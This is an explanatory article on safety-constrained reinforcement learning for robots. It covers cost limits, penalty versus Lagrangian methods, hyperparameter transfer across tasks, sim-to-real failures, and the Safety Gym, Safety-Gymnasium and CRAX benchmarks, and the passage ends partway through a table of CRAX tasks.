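# Safety-constrained robot learning: meeting cost limits with the same hyperparameters across tasks

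## What is a cost limit, and what does it mean to keep the settings the same?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a controller, usually for a robot, to do a task while limiting unsafe events. The controller learns from two numbers, a reward that measures progress on the task and a cost that records unsafe events, such as a wheeled robot entering a forbidden zone or a walking robot exceeding its speed limit. An engineer sets a cost limit, and the learning algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward within it.

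The algorithms also have their own settings, such as how fast they learn, and engineers commonly find good values through trial runs. A practical question is whether one set of values can keep cost under the limit on many different tasks. The question is hard to state precisely because researchers use both "limit" and "same settings" loosely.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each time step the controller, called the policy and written π, reads the robot's sensors and outputs an action, such as a force on a motor. The environment (the real world or, far more often, a simulator) then returns a reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a simple robot named Point has to drive to a goal circle. It earns a small reward for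 moving closer and a larger one for arriving. Then a new goal appears elsewhere.

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Over thousands of episodes of training, the algorithm adjusts the policy, which in this field is a neural network, to increase the return. Ray and colleagues trained the Point robot for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes.

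Chance affects the network's starting weights, the exploratory actions and the layout of obstacles. A number called the seed fixes all of these for one training run, and two runs that differ only in their seed can score very differently. To measure this variation, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight tasks in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs on graphics processors. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side of that average. It shrank to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first three runs happened to agree.

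### Cost, and the limit on it

Safety Gym's cost is about as simple as a cost can be. It is 1 on any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. Adding it up over an episode gives the episodic cost. The standard mathematical form of the problem, the constrained Markov decision process, asks for

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

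where

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the episodes the policy could produce, and $d$ is the cost limit. Many papers discount later steps, multiplying the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1, but the limit usually applies to the undiscounted total. For example, Tomilin and colleagues define their problem with discounting but judge the trained policies on undiscounted cost.

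Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and set d = 25, so 2.5% of steps may be unsafe on average. Later benchmarks kept this limit, including Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Ji, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used algorithm that ignores cost, and divided its episodic cost by the limit. The result was 1.93 on the easier version of Point's goal task, a cost of about 48, and 38.33 for a four-legged robot running under a speed limit, a cost of about 958. To meet the limit, Point would have to roughly halve its unsafe steps, while the four-legged robot would have to eliminate nearly all of them.

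(The 2.5% reading holds only for costs of 0 and 1. In one CRAX task the cost grows with how far a foot sinks into a hazard zone, and there 25 does not count steps at all.)

The limit also bounds only the average cost per episode. A policy that finishes nine episodes with no cost and runs up 250 in the tenth meets a limit of 25 exactly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate this form from a stricter one, in which the total must stay under the limit in every episode with probability one. They also use the inequality that the chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. If that expected number is 25, the inequality gives no information about the chance of an accident, since no probability exceeds 1. To use this inequality to cap collisions at one episode in a hundred,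 an engineer would have to set the limit at 0.01.

Robotics applications often need a limit on the probability of a collision. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to this. They built a method that accepts either kind of limit, and ran policies trained with it on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

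Only a limit of zero on average cost ensures that practically every episode also meets the limit. Cost is never negative, so the average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. For this reason, *SB-TRPO* (2025), which deals with hard safety constraints, runs the comparison methods with the limit at 0.

Reported costs are also averaged over seeds. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) reports a method with an average cost of 24.85 on a button-pressing task with a limit of 25, which counts as compliance. The standard deviation across its ten seeds was 8.39, so some of the trained policies almost certainly broke the limit. Other measures, such as the share of episodes with no cost, show this better than the mean.

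### Why a constraint and not a penalty

An easier way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight, subtract it from the reward, and train as usual. Ray and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right weight before training. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large, and the engineer finds out which only after the run has finished. Second, a fixed weight doesn't account for safety during training, even if the final policy is safe.

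Below a certain level, further reductions in cost generally no longer make the system usefully safer. A cost limit specifies that level directly. A penalty has no such threshold, so training continues to give up return for ever smaller reductions in cost.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which no fixed penalty weight produces the right answer. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, where sin x equals the limit exactly. Replacing the constraint with a penalty of fixed weight c gives the objective cos x + c·sin x. This function is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one of the two ends. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint fails. For c above 1 it is at 0, where the constraint holds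 with far more room than necessary and cos x is at its largest.

How far this applies to robots is debatable. Spoor and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Paternain and others that constrained reinforcement learning has no "duality gap", which means that solving the penalised problem with the best weight can in principle recover the constrained optimum. The claim that no weight works is therefore much weaker here. Finding the weight is still difficult, and Paternain's group wrote that it "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

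Spoor and colleagues trained policies on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 different fixed weights, then picked the best weight for each task and limit. With a limit of 25, the average cost was still only 4.75 on a circling task, far below the limit, and 28.05 on a box-pushing task, above it. Part of the miss probably comes from the smoothed curves they used to choose the weights, but an engineer tuning a real system would have no better curves to use.

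Most constrained methods still put a weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier, but they raise it while cost is above the limit and lower it while cost is below. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO with cost subtracted from the reward against PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight during training, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, the first method met the limit on 88%, 38% and 25% of tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian on 88%, 100% and 100%. But PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest reward of any method that met the limit in only two of the 24 cases.

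An adjustable weight also has settings, including at least a step size that controls how quickly the weight changes. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a penalty weight determines which problem the training solves, while a step size affects only how well it solves the intended problem. On a small classification problem with a target level of 70%, they tried the same 20 values in both roles. Fifteen worked as step sizes and none as penalty weights, though they concede that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. They also concede that the adjustable weight can oscillate, that the fixes for this add more hyperparameters, and that having to tune these for every new problem discourages people from using the methods. The last point matters most for robots, because an adjustable weight loses much of its practical advantage over a penalty if its step size needs a new search on every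 task.

### Three things that all go by the name of settings

When a paper reports "the same settings on all tasks", the phrase can refer to any of three things.

Hyperparameters are settings of the learning algorithm, such as the learning rate, the size of the neural network, the number of steps between updates, and the step size of the Lagrange multiplier. Outside training, they matter only through their effect on the result.

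The cost limit is part of the safety specification, so an engineer who raises it from 25 to 35 has relaxed the requirement, even if every other setting stays the same. Ray and colleagues call the limit, d, a "hyperparameter" in their formulas, but elsewhere they leave the choice of threshold to the human designer of the system, which is the better description. Tomilin and colleagues tried PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35 and found that it adapted to each. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it.

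Task features are the robot, the obstacles, the length of an episode and the rule that generates cost. Some of these include numbers that look like settings, such as the speed limits in the CRAX benchmark. At the easiest level, the four-legged Ant may run at up to 2.62 metres per second and the one-legged Hopper at up to 0.74, because CRAX sets each limit relative to the speed the same robot reaches without constraints. These limits are part of the task, so a learning method cannot change them.

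There are decent reasons to vary the cost limit between tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that researchers typically scale it to the difficulty of the task. When the paper applied a limit of 20 to every Safety-Gymnasium task it used, all methods' returns on the pushing and button tasks fell to near zero, so the results on those tasks didn't distinguish the methods. Spoor and colleagues recommend limits from 5 to 400, depending on the task. A test of whether a method works without retuning must therefore keep the hyperparameters the same across tasks, but the cost limit can change. Using one limit everywhere while changing the hyperparameters doesn't test this.

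### Four degrees of sameness

Even for hyperparameters alone, "the same" comes in degrees.

The strictest meaning is *identical everywhere*, a single configuration for every task in the comparison. Spoor and colleagues used one table of values for their two automatic ways of updating the multiplier on all eight tasks, four with the Point robot and four with running robots. The learning rate was 0.0003 throughout, and the multiplier always started at 1. The method in *SB-TRPO* has one new parameter, a bias towards safety, which stays at 0.75 on all tasks. That value came from a light search between 0.6 and 0.9, so a single configuration may still have been tuned once for the whole set of tasks.

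Hyperparameters can also be *fixed per benchmark suite*. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), which studies tasks that change over time, used an automated search to choose the values separately for each benchmark. For the safe methods, the search selected for high return while taking cost into account, and it used the nominal version of each environment, without changes such as damage to the robot.

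In a narrower arrangement, settings are *fixed per robot or task family*. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps between updates for Point and for Car, a wheeled robot, but 60,000 for the four-legged Doggo, whatever the task. This is a mild form of tuning, but the engineer has to know in advance which family a new robot belongs to.

*Per-task tuning* is at the far end. The fixed weights in the study by Spoor and colleagues are a clear example, because the choice of weight depended on both the task and the limit. Trying 25 weights with ten seeds each took 250 training runs per task, at about 23 processor-core hours a run. The automatic updates used one table of values and took ten runs for each task and limit.

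## Why does retuning for each task matter on a physical robot?

Tuning hyperparameters requires trial runs, and some will use poor settings that break the cost limit, sometimes for the whole run. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot they can be collisions, falls or strained joints. Retuning for each task means more of these accidents every time, which is the argument for using one configuration across tasks.

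The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of an undesirable result, a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly. Less obvious events can also cause damage. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) includes work with the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot whose legs can strike each other even when every joint is within its range. The researchers warn that these collisions can make the robot fall or seriously damage it.

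Even with good hyperparameters, a robot can be unsafe during training, because the standard cost limit applies only to the final policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a stricter requirement for robots that learn on the real system. The policy $\pi_n$ in every training episode $n$ must satisfy $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$. The robot may perform badly while it learns, as long as it stays within the cost limit.

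### What tuning on the robot would take

Suppose a training run takes 35 million steps, 3.5 times as many as Ray and colleagues used for the simulated Point robot, and the real robot acts 50 times a second. The run lasts 700,000 seconds, or about 8 days, not counting time for charging, repairs or picking the robot up after falls. Trying 25 values of the weight on cost, as Spoor and colleagues did in simulation, would take one robot about 200 days, or more than five years with their ten seeds per value.

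Unsafe steps also accumulate. A run that just meets the usual limit, averaging 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, contains 875,000 of them. At 50 steps a second, that is nearly five hours of unsafe behaviour. If all 25 runs did this well, the search would contain about 22 million unsafe steps. Some runs would do much worse, since the search is meant to find out which weights are too small.

The 35 million is an assumption, and real figures vary widely. Mestres and colleagues trained a crawling policy for their humanoid on about 790 million steps. At 50 steps a second, one robot would have to crawl nonstop for six months. They used 4,096 simulated humanoids at once, so each needed little more than an hour of simulated time.

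At the other extreme, *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot with six wheeled legs for a million steps at ten steps a second, or about 28 hours. Twenty-five runs of that length would fit into a month. When an algorithm needs so few steps, time is no longer the main obstacle to tuning on hardware, but accidents remain a problem.

### Could the tuning happen in simulation?

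The main objection to this argument is that few roboticists would do any of this tuning on a real machine. An engineer can train in a simulator, try as many settings as necessary, and put only the finished policy on the robot. As and colleagues trained each of their Go1 policies in roughly an hour on one graphics card, so trying 25 values would take about a day. Retuning for a new task then takes some computing and some of an engineer's attention, but doesn't damage the robot.

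This is a strong objection. If an engineer can simulate a task accurately before the robot starts work, most of the arithmetic above no longer applies. But the objection depends on the simulator predicting the cost correctly, and As and colleagues found that it often doesn't.

The experiments used domain randomisation, the usual way to prepare a simulated policy for the real world. The policy trains in many copies of the simulator with different physical properties, such as friction or motor strength, in the hope that the real robot's properties fall somewhere among them. A remote-controlled race car and the Go1, which had to walk at commanded speeds, ran policies trained this way without further learning on the real machines. The car had five trials and the Go1 had ten. For the Go1, the cost was 1 on any step where a joint entered the outer quarter of its range.

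On both machines, domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO instead of their original algorithm and saw the same pattern.

Their explanation takes the form of an inequality. In simplified notation,

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + G(\pi),$$

where $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost over the simulated copies, and $G$ grows with the difference between how the simulated and the real robot move in the situations that the policy $\pi$ gets into. To be sure of meeting the limit, an engineer needs the whole right-hand side to be at most $d$. Tuning in simulation checks only the first term.

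Tuning probably makes the mismatch more dangerous. An engineer who compares 25 settings will tend to pick the one with the highest return among those whose simulated cost is under the limit. Its cost will usually be just under the limit, which leaves almost no room for $G$.

Training with more varied simulators does not always keep a policy within its cost limit. As and colleagues trained policies for a simulated race car in a simple simulator and tested them in a more realistic one. They widened the range of the car's throttle parameter in stages from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policies still broke the limit.

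The paper's own method, SPiDR, runs each training step through several differently randomised simulators and measures how much the predicted next states differ. It multiplies this difference by a weight and adds it to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the predictions differ. SPiDR met the limit on both real machines. On the car it also scored higher than domain randomisation, whose faster policies tended to overshoot the target.

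The weight on disagreement also has to be set, though, and As and colleagues made the final choice on the robot. In simulation, they found the range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. They then tested the policy with the largest weight on the real robot and worked down through smaller weights until the measured cost came close to the limit. This is still tuning on hardware, but it is much milder than the 200-day search because each attempt is a short test of a finished policy, and the most cautious policy goes first.

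They also tested RAMU, an existing algorithm for safe learning under uncertain physics, with its default hyperparameters. On the real Go1, RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU's default settings failed on a new robot, although the comparison favors SPiDR because tests on the robot informed SPiDR's weight but not RAMU's settings.

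### Constrained learning on real robots

Two other hardware studies support the objection more than they undermine it. In both, policies trained entirely in simulation worked on the real machine.

Mestres and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three skills on a Unitree G1 humanoid, and another for a Crazyflie, a small drone. While walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres off the ground and its body within set angles. While squatting, it had to stay above 0.4 metres, and while crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres. The drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds and stay at least 0.1 metres from obstacles, some of which moved towards it.

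For the squatting task, they also trained ordinary PPO with a penalty for unsafe states, trying several penalty weights. With a well-chosen weight, it was about as safe as their own method and earned similar rewards, but they describe the right weight as "very task-dependent" and see no clear way to choose it in advance. On the drone, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable. This is direct evidence for the first half of the argument, that a simple method's settings don't carry over between tasks.

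Their own method has no penalty weight. It takes an ordinary PPO update and replaces it when the update would conflict with the safety constraint. A number called α controls how firmly each update pushes an excessive cost back towards the limit, β discourages large updates, and h is a step size. They report that these needed little tuning on the drone, but they did not use a single configuration for everything:

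| Setting | Squatting and crawling | Walking | Drone flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in each layer of the network | 512, 256, 128 | 256, 128, 64 | 256, 256, 256 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Steps per simulated robot between updates | 24 | 32 | 24 |
| Step size h | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| α | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.1 |
| β | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three safety settings stayed the same across the humanoid's skills, although walking used a different network and learning rate. The value of α differed by a factor of 5,000 between the humanoid and the drone.

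Apart from estimation errors, Mestres and colleagues' analysis guarantees that each update multiplies an existing violation by at most 1 − αh. With the drone's values of α and h, the violation shrinks by at least 1.5% per update. With the humanoid's values, the guaranteed reduction is 0.001% per update, or about 8% over the roughly 8,000 updates of the crawling run. The simulated humanoid still learned to crawl within its height limit, so the method works better than this guarantee, which they acknowledge is loose. But an engineer can't use the theory to choose α for the next robot.

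In simulation, they measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, over five seeds. The target was at most 10% of episodes for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. To train towards this, they used a per-step cost to limit the average number of unsafe steps per episode to 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone. The drone's episodes last 1,000 steps, and its limit is 500 times stricter than the usual 25.

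That cap holds exactly only without discounting, and they discounted the cost by 0.99 per step because training went better that way. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a violation, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. They give a correction that would restore the guarantee, but it would make the constraint more conservative.

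They report that the real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. They give no count of violations for either machine, so the hardware runs show that the policies transferred but not how often they would break the limit. The Go1 trials are more informative on this point because As and colleagues could compute the same cost on the robot as in the simulator. They based the cost on joint positions, which the real robot measures reliably.

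Ishihara and colleagues at Sony used only constraints, with no reward. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs and had to stand up from a random pose. Twelve constraints fixed the final position of the hips and knees to within 0.001 radians or metres. Others required the robot not to fall, not to touch the floor with its body, to keep its hip joints below 2 radians per second, and to finish level.

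The algorithm adjusted a separate Lagrange multiplier for each constraint during training. An engineer could not realistically have tuned these 16 weights by hand, since trying just two values of each gives 65,536 combinations. The researchers wrote five reward functions by hand and none brought the robot upright, although they don't claim that no reward function could.

The policy ran on the real robot without any training on real data and stood up from all 19 starting poses, including nine harder ones not used in the simulated tests. This was the only hardware task, so the results don't show whether the same settings would work on another. One setting, the number of past actions the policy receives as input, changed from three in simulation to five on the robot. This enlarges that part of the input from 36 numbers to 60, so the real robot must have used a separately trained network.

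The 19 successes are completed tasks. The constraint measurements come from simulation and are averages over ten runs. Adding the hip speed limit cut the peak speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second. With all the constraints in place, the peak was 1.7, under the limit of 2. The body touched the floor for 0.6% of the task, though the constraint allowed no contact.

### Robots whose tasks change after deployment

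Tuning in simulation also requires the engineer to know the task beforehand. A robot may later move to a different building, carry a heavier load or wear out a joint. The engineer can update the simulator and retrain, but only after someone notices the change and works out how to model it. Otherwise the robot has to adapt on the real system, where the original argument against retuning applies.

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, is designed for this kind of learning. It needs a fallback policy that is safe but may perform poorly, such as a cautious one from a simulator. At each step, the algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then hands over to the fallback policy. The robot goes ahead only if

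$$\sum_{\tau<t} \gamma^{\tau} c_{\tau} + \gamma^{t}\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

where $Q$ is the pessimistic estimate for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Otherwise the fallback policy takes control.

The algorithm does its riskier exploration in a world model that it learns from the robot's data. Simulated episodes in this model end as soon as the fallback would step in, which pushes the new policy towards good behaviour that never triggers it. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every real episode meets the limit, and they also ran the method on hardware.

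The proof assumes known bounds on how sharply the robot's motion and costs can change, a learned model with reliable uncertainty estimates, and a safe fallback policy. It also contains something like a hyperparameter, because the factor that sets the amount of pessimism changes from robot to robot with the number of state variables and the noise level.

Another approach is meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks in advance so that a new one takes less learning. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) adds a cost limit to this. The method allows violations in simulated training but not on the new task.

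In the simulator, the algorithm draws many tasks from the family and keeps a smaller set that covers nearly all of them. It learns a near-optimal policy for each task in the set, plus one safe policy that meets the limit on all of them with some margin. On the new task, it starts with the safe policy alone. It then picks the most promising of the near-optimal policies and uses it in a fraction α of episodes (unrelated to the α above), with the safe policy in the rest. If the measured reward or cost strays too far from what the simulator predicted, it discards that policy and tries another. Otherwise, it raises α towards 1.

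The first value of α comes from the margin. Ignoring estimation errors, it is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{v}{v + 2/(1-\gamma)},$$

where $v$ is the margin by which the safe policy meets the limit. With a margin of 1 and γ = 0.9, α₁ is 1/21, so the candidate runs in about one episode in 21. That is rare enough for the average cost to stay within the limit even if the candidate is as unsafe as the problem allows.

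This kind of safety has a weakness on a physical robot. The algorithm draws one of the two policies at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, so in one episode in 21 an untested policy has full control of the machine. The mixture is guaranteed to meet the limit only on average, and it could still wreck the robot.

The guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and that a single policy is safe, with a margin, on every task in the family. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of a driving policy that avoids collisions in every situation in the family. Halving the margin quadruples the amount of real data the method needs. If the tasks vary in many independent ways, the simulated training helps little.

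The simulated tasks also have to cover the family very finely. Roughly speaking, the proof needs a simulated task that differs from the real one by at most ε in rewards, costs, starting states and motion. At γ = 0.9, ε can be at most 1/1,538 of the margin. At 0.99, the value that both Mestres and colleagues and Ishihara and colleagues used, it can be at most about 1/159,000. No one could build a simulator of a walking robot that meets this requirement.

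Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment is small. It used a 7 by 7 grid in which the robot had to reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells. The tasks differed only in how often the robot moved at random instead of as intended. Across ten test tasks, the method lost about half as much reward during learning as the best alternative. The alternatives all started from the same safe policy and also stayed safe, so the experiment is evidence of faster learning but not of better safety. Ni and Kamgarpour leave tasks outside the training family to future work, and a robot with a newly damaged leg could easily be such a task.

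## What do Safety Gymnasium and similar benchmarks test?

Most of the evidence on whether hyperparameters carry over between tasks comes from simulated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare algorithms. The main ones for safe robot learning go back to Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. They mostly contain driving and walking tasks with a cost signal, and these tasks differ much more than their shared cost limit of 25 suggests.

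### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym so that users can combine a robot, a task and things to avoid. The simplest robot, Point, slides on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so it has to coordinate both motors even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can complete a task.

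Each robot can do three tasks. In Goal, it drives to one marked circle after another. In Button, it touches whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it moves a box into the goal circle.

Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but shouldn't. Vases are small blocks that it should not touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are fast-moving objects that it has to avoid. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The simulator can report a separate cost for each kind of object, but Ray and colleagues merged these costs for the benchmark, so a robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard gets a cost of 1, the same as for doing either alone.

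The difficulty level sets how many unsafe objects are on the floor. Level 0 has none and is used to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. Three robots, three tasks and the two levels with costs make 18 constrained environments, each named for its robot, task and level, as in PointGoal1. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorising one safe route.

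Training on all 18 tasks takes a lot of computing, so Ray and colleagues recommended a set of six for researchers who can't run them all. The set includes every robot, type of task and difficulty level at least once, but four of the six tasks use Point, which is particularly easy to control. Only one uses a legged robot, so success on all six shows that a method's settings work for a legged robot on just one task.

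Ray and colleagues also proposed using pairs of tasks to study transfer, for example by training a policy on level 1 and then moving it to level 2, where the safety requirements are different. This tests whether a trained policy adapts. Testing whether hyperparameters carry over instead requires training a new policy on each task with the same settings.

### What Safety-Gymnasium kept and added

Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the physics simulator MuJoCo that stopped receiving updates after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite on MuJoCo directly. They kept the three robots, the three tasks and the objects, and adjusted Point and Car, which had tended to oscillate. They also added the robots Racecar, which steers with its front wheels like a real car, and Ant, which has four legs and eight motors.

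One of the new tasks, Circle, rewards the robot for moving fast around a ring. The reward at each step is

$$\frac{v_y x - v_x y}{1 + |\rho - R|},$$

where $(x, y)$ is the robot's position, $(v_x, v_y)$ its velocity, $\rho$ its distance from the centre and $R$ the radius of the ring. But two walls, which the simulator draws but the robot can pass through, cut off the sides of the ring, and the cost is 1 on every step that the robot spends beyond them. The best safe path therefore follows the ring at the top and bottom and runs straight along the walls at the sides. In another new task, Run, the robot starts in a random direction at a set speed and has to reach the opposite side of the map.

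Other additions test quite different abilities:

- In the camera tasks, the policy gets colour images, with or without depth. The scenes include a construction site and a racetrack.
- In the multi-agent tasks, several policies control parts of one body, such as the front and back legs of Ant. Safety-Gymnasium's *multi goal* page describes a version with separate robots that must reach goals of their own colour without colliding.
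- In the robot-hand tasks, one simulated hand throws a ball to another. One version has a cost of 1 whenever a joint at the base of the forefinger bends sideways by more than 10 degrees, although it can physically reach 20.

Safety-Gymnasium has continued to grow, and its current documentation also lists tasks in which a robot called FreightFranka closes a drawer or picks up and places objects.

Ji and colleagues released a companion library, SafePO, with 16 algorithms, and tested them on 54 tasks. When they compared their code with older versions of the same algorithms, they found that results could depend on the implementation even when the algorithm, task and limit were nominally the same. With the limit at 25, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on PointGoal1 was 1.50 times the limit in SafePO but 0.77 times the limit in OpenAI's original code.

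### One episode of PointGoal1

According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the simulator starts an episode by placing the robot, a goal, eight hazards and one vase at random in a square 3 metres wide. The vase carries no cost at this level.

At each step the policy receives 60 numbers. Twelve come from motion sensors, which measure things like acceleration and speed. The other 48 come from a simulated lidar, which measures distance in all directions and gives 16 readings each for the goal, hazards and vases. The policy returns two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the forward or backward force and one for turning.

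If $D_t$ is the distance to the goal at step $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, plus a bonus when the robot arrives. The episode lasts 1,000 steps.

The distance rewards on the way to a goal add up to $\beta$ times how much closer the robot has moved to it, whatever route it took. A detour around a hazard therefore doesn't reduce this total, but it takes time, so the robot can reach fewer goals before the episode ends.

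Suppose a fast robot reaches a goal every 50 steps, or 20 in an episode. On four of these trips, the straight line to the goal crosses a hazard, and the robot spends 12 steps inside each one. If every step in a hazard costs 1, the episodic cost is 48, very close to what PPO averaged. The robot could meet the limit by going around two of the four hazards, which cuts the cost to 24. If each detour takes 25 extra steps, the two detours together lose the robot only one goal out of 20.

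These trips are invented, but Tomilin and colleagues report a similar pair of real episodes in CRAX's version of the task. A policy trained with PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals. A policy trained with CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost, went around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals.

The next level, PointGoal2, is harder. It has ten hazards and ten vases in a larger square, and the robot now incurs a cost if it touches or moves a vase.

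The assumption that each step in a hazard costs 1 comes from Safety Gym. In Safety-Gymnasium's description of its objects, the cost is instead a constant times $r - h$, where $r$ is the hazard's radius and $h$ is the robot's distance from its centre. With a constant of 1 and a radius of 0.2 metres, no step could cost more than 0.2, so a limit of 25 would allow at least 125 steps inside a hazard instead of 25. Comparing costs between papers therefore requires knowing which rule the researchers used.

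### Speed limits

In the speed-limit tasks, the robot earns reward for running, and the cost is 1 on any step where it exceeds a set speed. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the top speed the robot reached after a million steps of PPO training without constraints. For Ant, this is about 2.62 metres per second.

Reward and cost conflict much more directly under a speed limit than in PointGoal1, where a hazard only matters when it lies between the robot and its goal. A running robot that ignores the speed limit breaks it on almost every step, because the limit is well below the speed the robot is learning to reach.

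The speed limits also changed between version 0 and version 1 of the tasks. The limit for Hopper roughly doubled, the one for a simple swimming robot rose almost fivefold, and the one for Humanoid fell by 40%. Costs from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though the tasks have almost the same names.

### How far apart the tasks lie

Unconstrained PPO gives a rough measure of how much a safe algorithm has to change a robot's behaviour. The costs below come from Ji and colleagues, and the last column follows from them:

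| Task | Average episodic cost of PPO | Reduction needed to reach 25 |
|---|---|---|
| DoggoPush1 | 32.7 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | 48.2 | 48% |
| PointGoal2 | 159.3 | 84% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 171.2 | 85% |
| CarButton1 | 398.8 | 94% |
| DoggoCircle1 | 828.5 | 97% |
| AntVelocity | 943.6 | 97% |

Ji and colleagues give a normalised cost of 38.33 for AntVelocity, which corresponds to an episodic cost of about 958 instead of 944. Several other tasks have similar small mismatches, perhaps because the two sets of figures come from different evaluation runs.

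A large reduction can be easy to achieve. A running robot can meet its speed limit in every episode by slowing down, whereas a robot in PointGoal2 needs a new route each time. Ji and colleagues found that the safe algorithms' scores were similar on the speed-limit tasks but varied much more on the navigation tasks, where the layouts are random.

Rewards differ across tasks even more than costs do. PPO's average return was 9,118 on the Humanoid running task and 0.46 on AntPush1, a ratio of about 20,000. A Lagrange multiplier has to balance these returns against costs that range from about 30 to 960.

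A task's difficulty level is also a poor guide to how far PPO's cost is from the limit. The cost more than tripled between PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, but it fell from 181 to 47 between CarPush1 and CarPush2, even though CarPush2 has more hazards.

The limit of 25 may also be stricter on some tasks than on others. Safety-Gymnasium's page on the Circle task now lists an episode length of 500 steps, so a limit of 25 allows 5% of steps to be unsafe, twice the share allowed in PointGoal1. The task has probably changed since 2023, because PPO's cost of 828.5 on DoggoCircle1 would be impossible in 500 steps that each cost at most 1.

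### CRAX and other suites

CRAX appeared in June 2026. Tomilin and colleagues based some of its tasks on Safety-Gymnasium but simulated everything on a graphics processor, which can run thousands of copies of a robot at once. It has eight tasks, each with three levels, and eight robots. The main experiments used one robot per task:

| Task | Robot | What adds to the cost | From level 1 to level 3 |
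|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point | Touching solid hazards or entering hazard areas | 12 hazards to 20, some of them solid |
| Circle | Point | Leaving the permitted area or entering a hazard | Smaller area, and two hazards instead of none |
| Push | Point | As in Goal | Goal stands still, then moves |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Exceeding the speed limit | 1.41 to 0.71 metres per second |
| Height | Humanoid | Rising above a ceiling | 1.30 to 1.00 metres |
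| Lift | Spider, a robot with six legs | Putting a restricted foot on the ground | Two restricted feet to four |
| Pathway | Walker2d, a robot with two legs | Stepping in a hazard zone, or falling | Largest gap between zones shrinks from 6 to 2 metres |
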